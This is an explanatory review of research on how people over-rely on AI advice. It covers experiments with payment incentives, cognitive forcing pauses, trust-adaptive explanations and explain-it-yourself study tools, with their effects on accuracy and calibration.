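Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people mistakenly believed the AI's advice. In experiment 2, people who had the AI and earned money for accuracy reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the break-even point of 50%. If they really were that confident, answering was the sensible choice. The researchers leave open which explanation is correct.

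### What payment changed

Payment restored only a little caution. In experiment 2, it had no significant effect on how often people said "I don't know". In experiment 3, with the constant reminders, it raised the rate among people with the AI from 2% to 8%, far below the 32% among people who had neither the AI nor the payment.

Payment did more for accuracy. In each of the three experiments, it recovered roughly a third of the right answers lost because of the AI. People paid for accuracy asked for less advice (4.53 times out of six in experiment 3, compared with 5.27 without payment). In experiment 4 nobody could avoid the advice, yet payment doubled the number of right answers, so people must also have overruled the advice more often.

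The remaining over-reliance cost people money. By the rates in the table, people with the AI in experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it. They would have lost nothing if they had declined every question.

The advice was deliberately wrong, so the experiments can show over-reliance but not whether people would still have accepted good advice. Outside the experiment, people who rejected all advice would also reject correct answers, since three newer commercial models that the researchers tried in July 2026 often answered five of the six questions correctly.

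Shaw and Nave come closer to testing this, because their assistant was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In an experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Accurate advice also increased the gains from the bonus and feedback, so people had evidently not stopped using the assistant. But they received the bonus and feedback together, so it is impossible to tell how much the money contributed.

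Chatbot users rarely get either, though they often have more than a few cents at stake. High stakes do little to help people who don't doubt the answer, such as the lawyers who cited six nonexistent cases.

### Making people think before they accept

A developer can't pay users to be right but can interrupt them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used cognitive forcing, a step added at the moment of decision that makes people think instead of following a habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than AI advice, to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

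The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and replaced it with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and it explained its suggestions. Some designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing, which meant people had to either click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

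| | No AI | AI, shown immediately | AI, cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed the right ingredient** | | | |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Also chose the best replacement** | | | |
| All questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient. Over-reliance in that choice fell from 64% to 48%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and people without AI still did much better on these questions.

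Over all questions, however, forcing brought no significant gain. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did somewhat worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, they removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. At these rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong on less than about a fifth of the questions.

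People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to give lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often. A company that chose a design by user ratings might pick one that leaves people more exposed to errors.

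Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefits for participants with higher and lower need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, though the lower half's increase was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, the upper half gained 21 points and the lower half 17, so the evidence for unequal benefits is weak. The upper half, who gained at least as much, trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

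*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The study's 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Responding to the user's trust

Buçinca and colleagues suggested using forcing only when it was likely to improve a decision. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to identify those moments from how much the user trusted the AI.

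Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. The researchers used this rating to decide what the AI would show on the next problem.

The researchers first observed how trust affected reliance, without intervening. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

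The remedies were meant to raise low trust and lower high trust. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a supporting explanation, because the user was likely to dismiss good advice. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds in advance for every possible answer, correct or not. In a separate experiment, people with high trust had to wait 10 seconds before making their final choice.

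In the science study, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option questions, with 30 people in each condition. Without AI help, they got 67% right. The study simulated two AIs, one that stated its confidence accurately and was right 71% of the time, and an overconfident one that was right 64% of the time. Showing supporting explanations when users' trust was low helped most with the overconfident AI. Showing explanations all the time, as in the experiments on explanations for everyone, was less useful and sometimes harmful. With the AI whose confidence was accurate, constant supporting explanations made low-trust users reject more of its correct answers.

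The researchers tested pauses only on science questions with the accurate AI. The 10-second wait when users' trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved decisions. Showing users a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking did not help when their trust was low.

In the medical study, doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. The study used only the accurate AI and had 20 doctors in each condition. Working alone, the doctors were right 74% of the time. Matching explanations to their trust again improved their decisions, while always showing supporting explanations made their decisions less accurate. For both science questions and diagnoses, showing supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high worked better than using either alone.

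The paper's headline results are up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy. They come from two different experiments, both with a simulated AI. The 38% is the largest reduction from showing supporting explanations when trust was low. Judging by the pattern of results, it probably comes from science questions with the overconfident AI. The 20% is the largest improvement from showing counter-explanations when trust was high. Both figures cover only problems where the user had first disagreed with the AI. Across all such disagreements, whatever the user's level of trust, the benefits were generally smaller.

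### The test with a language model

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and repeated the science task with 30 people in each of two groups. When trust was very low or very high, the group with matched explanations made 67.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 58.4% for the group without them. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Inappropriate reliance, which the researchers define as the sum of the two rates over all these cases, fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. This reduction is less than half the headline one, in both percentage points and relative terms, but it is still useful. The paper reports no significance test for it.

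The counter-explanations in this test also had an advantage over those from GPT-4o, because their presence showed users that the model's answers had been inconsistent. Llama answered each question ten times with its reasoning, and the majority answer became its advice. The counter-explanation was the reasoning for an answer that differed from the majority, so there was none if all ten agreed. GPT-4o, by contrast, could produce a counter-explanation for any answer.

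Some features of the experiments make all of these results uncertain. Supporting explanations in the simulated tests came with a 15-second wait, so part of their effect may have come from the pause. People with persistently extreme trust also supplied more data than others. When the researchers averaged by person, the trends were similar, but most conditions had fewer than 10 people with enough low-trust or high-trust problems to be included.

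The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the AI. Asking after every answer would be tiresome, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from information such as the AI's recent accuracy. Their best estimates correlated at 0.51 with people's own ratings. No estimation method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of high or low trust. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and perfect detection scores 1.

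Measuring a user's trust, even perfectly, does not show whether that trust is mistaken. A user who rates their trust in a model at 9 out of 10 when the model is right 95% of the time may be judging it well, and a counter-explanation could lead them to reject a good answer. Srinivasan and Thomason recognize this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability. They also urge developers to tell users that the system is tracking their trust, because a company could use the same information to manipulate them.

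### Students who had to explain the answer

Interruptions can also help people notice what they themselves don't understand. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested Deep3, a study tool built on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 85 students and recent graduates. They learned an academic concept and solved a puzzle about weighing coins, using either an ordinary chatbot or one of three Deep3 designs:

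- "future-self explanations", where the chatbot asked students to explain its answer in their own words and corrected misunderstandings
- contrastive learning, where it offered counterarguments and common misconceptions
- guided hints, where it led students towards the solution step by step.

Guided hints produced the largest learning gain. On a test of understanding after the puzzle, this group scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than the group with the ordinary chatbot (p = .002 after correction for multiple comparisons). The other differences in test scores, including all those on the concept task, were not significant after correction. The Deep3 groups also had summaries, quizzes and shorter answers, which the ordinary chatbot lacked, so the hints may not account for the whole gain.

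Future-self explanations produced the closest match between how well students thought they understood and how well they did. On the concept task, students with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3. With future-self explanations, the figures were 4.32 and 2.36. When both scales are converted to 0–100%, the gap shrinks from about 28 points to 4. Most of that change comes from higher test scores, but the increase in scores was not statistically significant.

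These results concern students' judgment of themselves, not of the model. Eleftheriou and colleagues planted no wrong answers and did not measure whether students accepted good advice and rejected bad. Someone who explains an idea badly may realize they need to study more without getting better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

### The cost in time and annoyance

A pause delays the user whether or not the AI is wrong. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 suggestions would take 50 minutes. Based on the averages in the meal experiment, people would remove the right ingredient about one more time across those 100 suggestions. Pausing only when trust is high would take less time, if software could detect those moments.

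The Deep3 study suggests that extra effort need not be unpleasant, since its four groups did not differ significantly in overall workload, trust or user experience. According to the text, students with future-self explanations finished the concept task faster than those with the ordinary chatbot, but the sign of the reported test statistic suggests that they took longer.

People can also pause without checking anything. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), a long pause before writing to the chatbot appeared among nine quiz participants with high over-reliance, but never in the groups with low over-reliance. The researchers think these users may have sensed a problem but failed to consult another source. Some heavily reliant participants discussed their doubts with the chatbot instead, and one reported that "it convinced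 me".

Making people more cautious would be the wrong remedy if they already give an AI too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment responded too little to the AI's predictions and put in less effort when it was confident. They work out which cases the AI should decide alone and when to show people its prediction. This could save people's effort for the cases where it improves the decision, but nobody would check the answers the AI gave alone.
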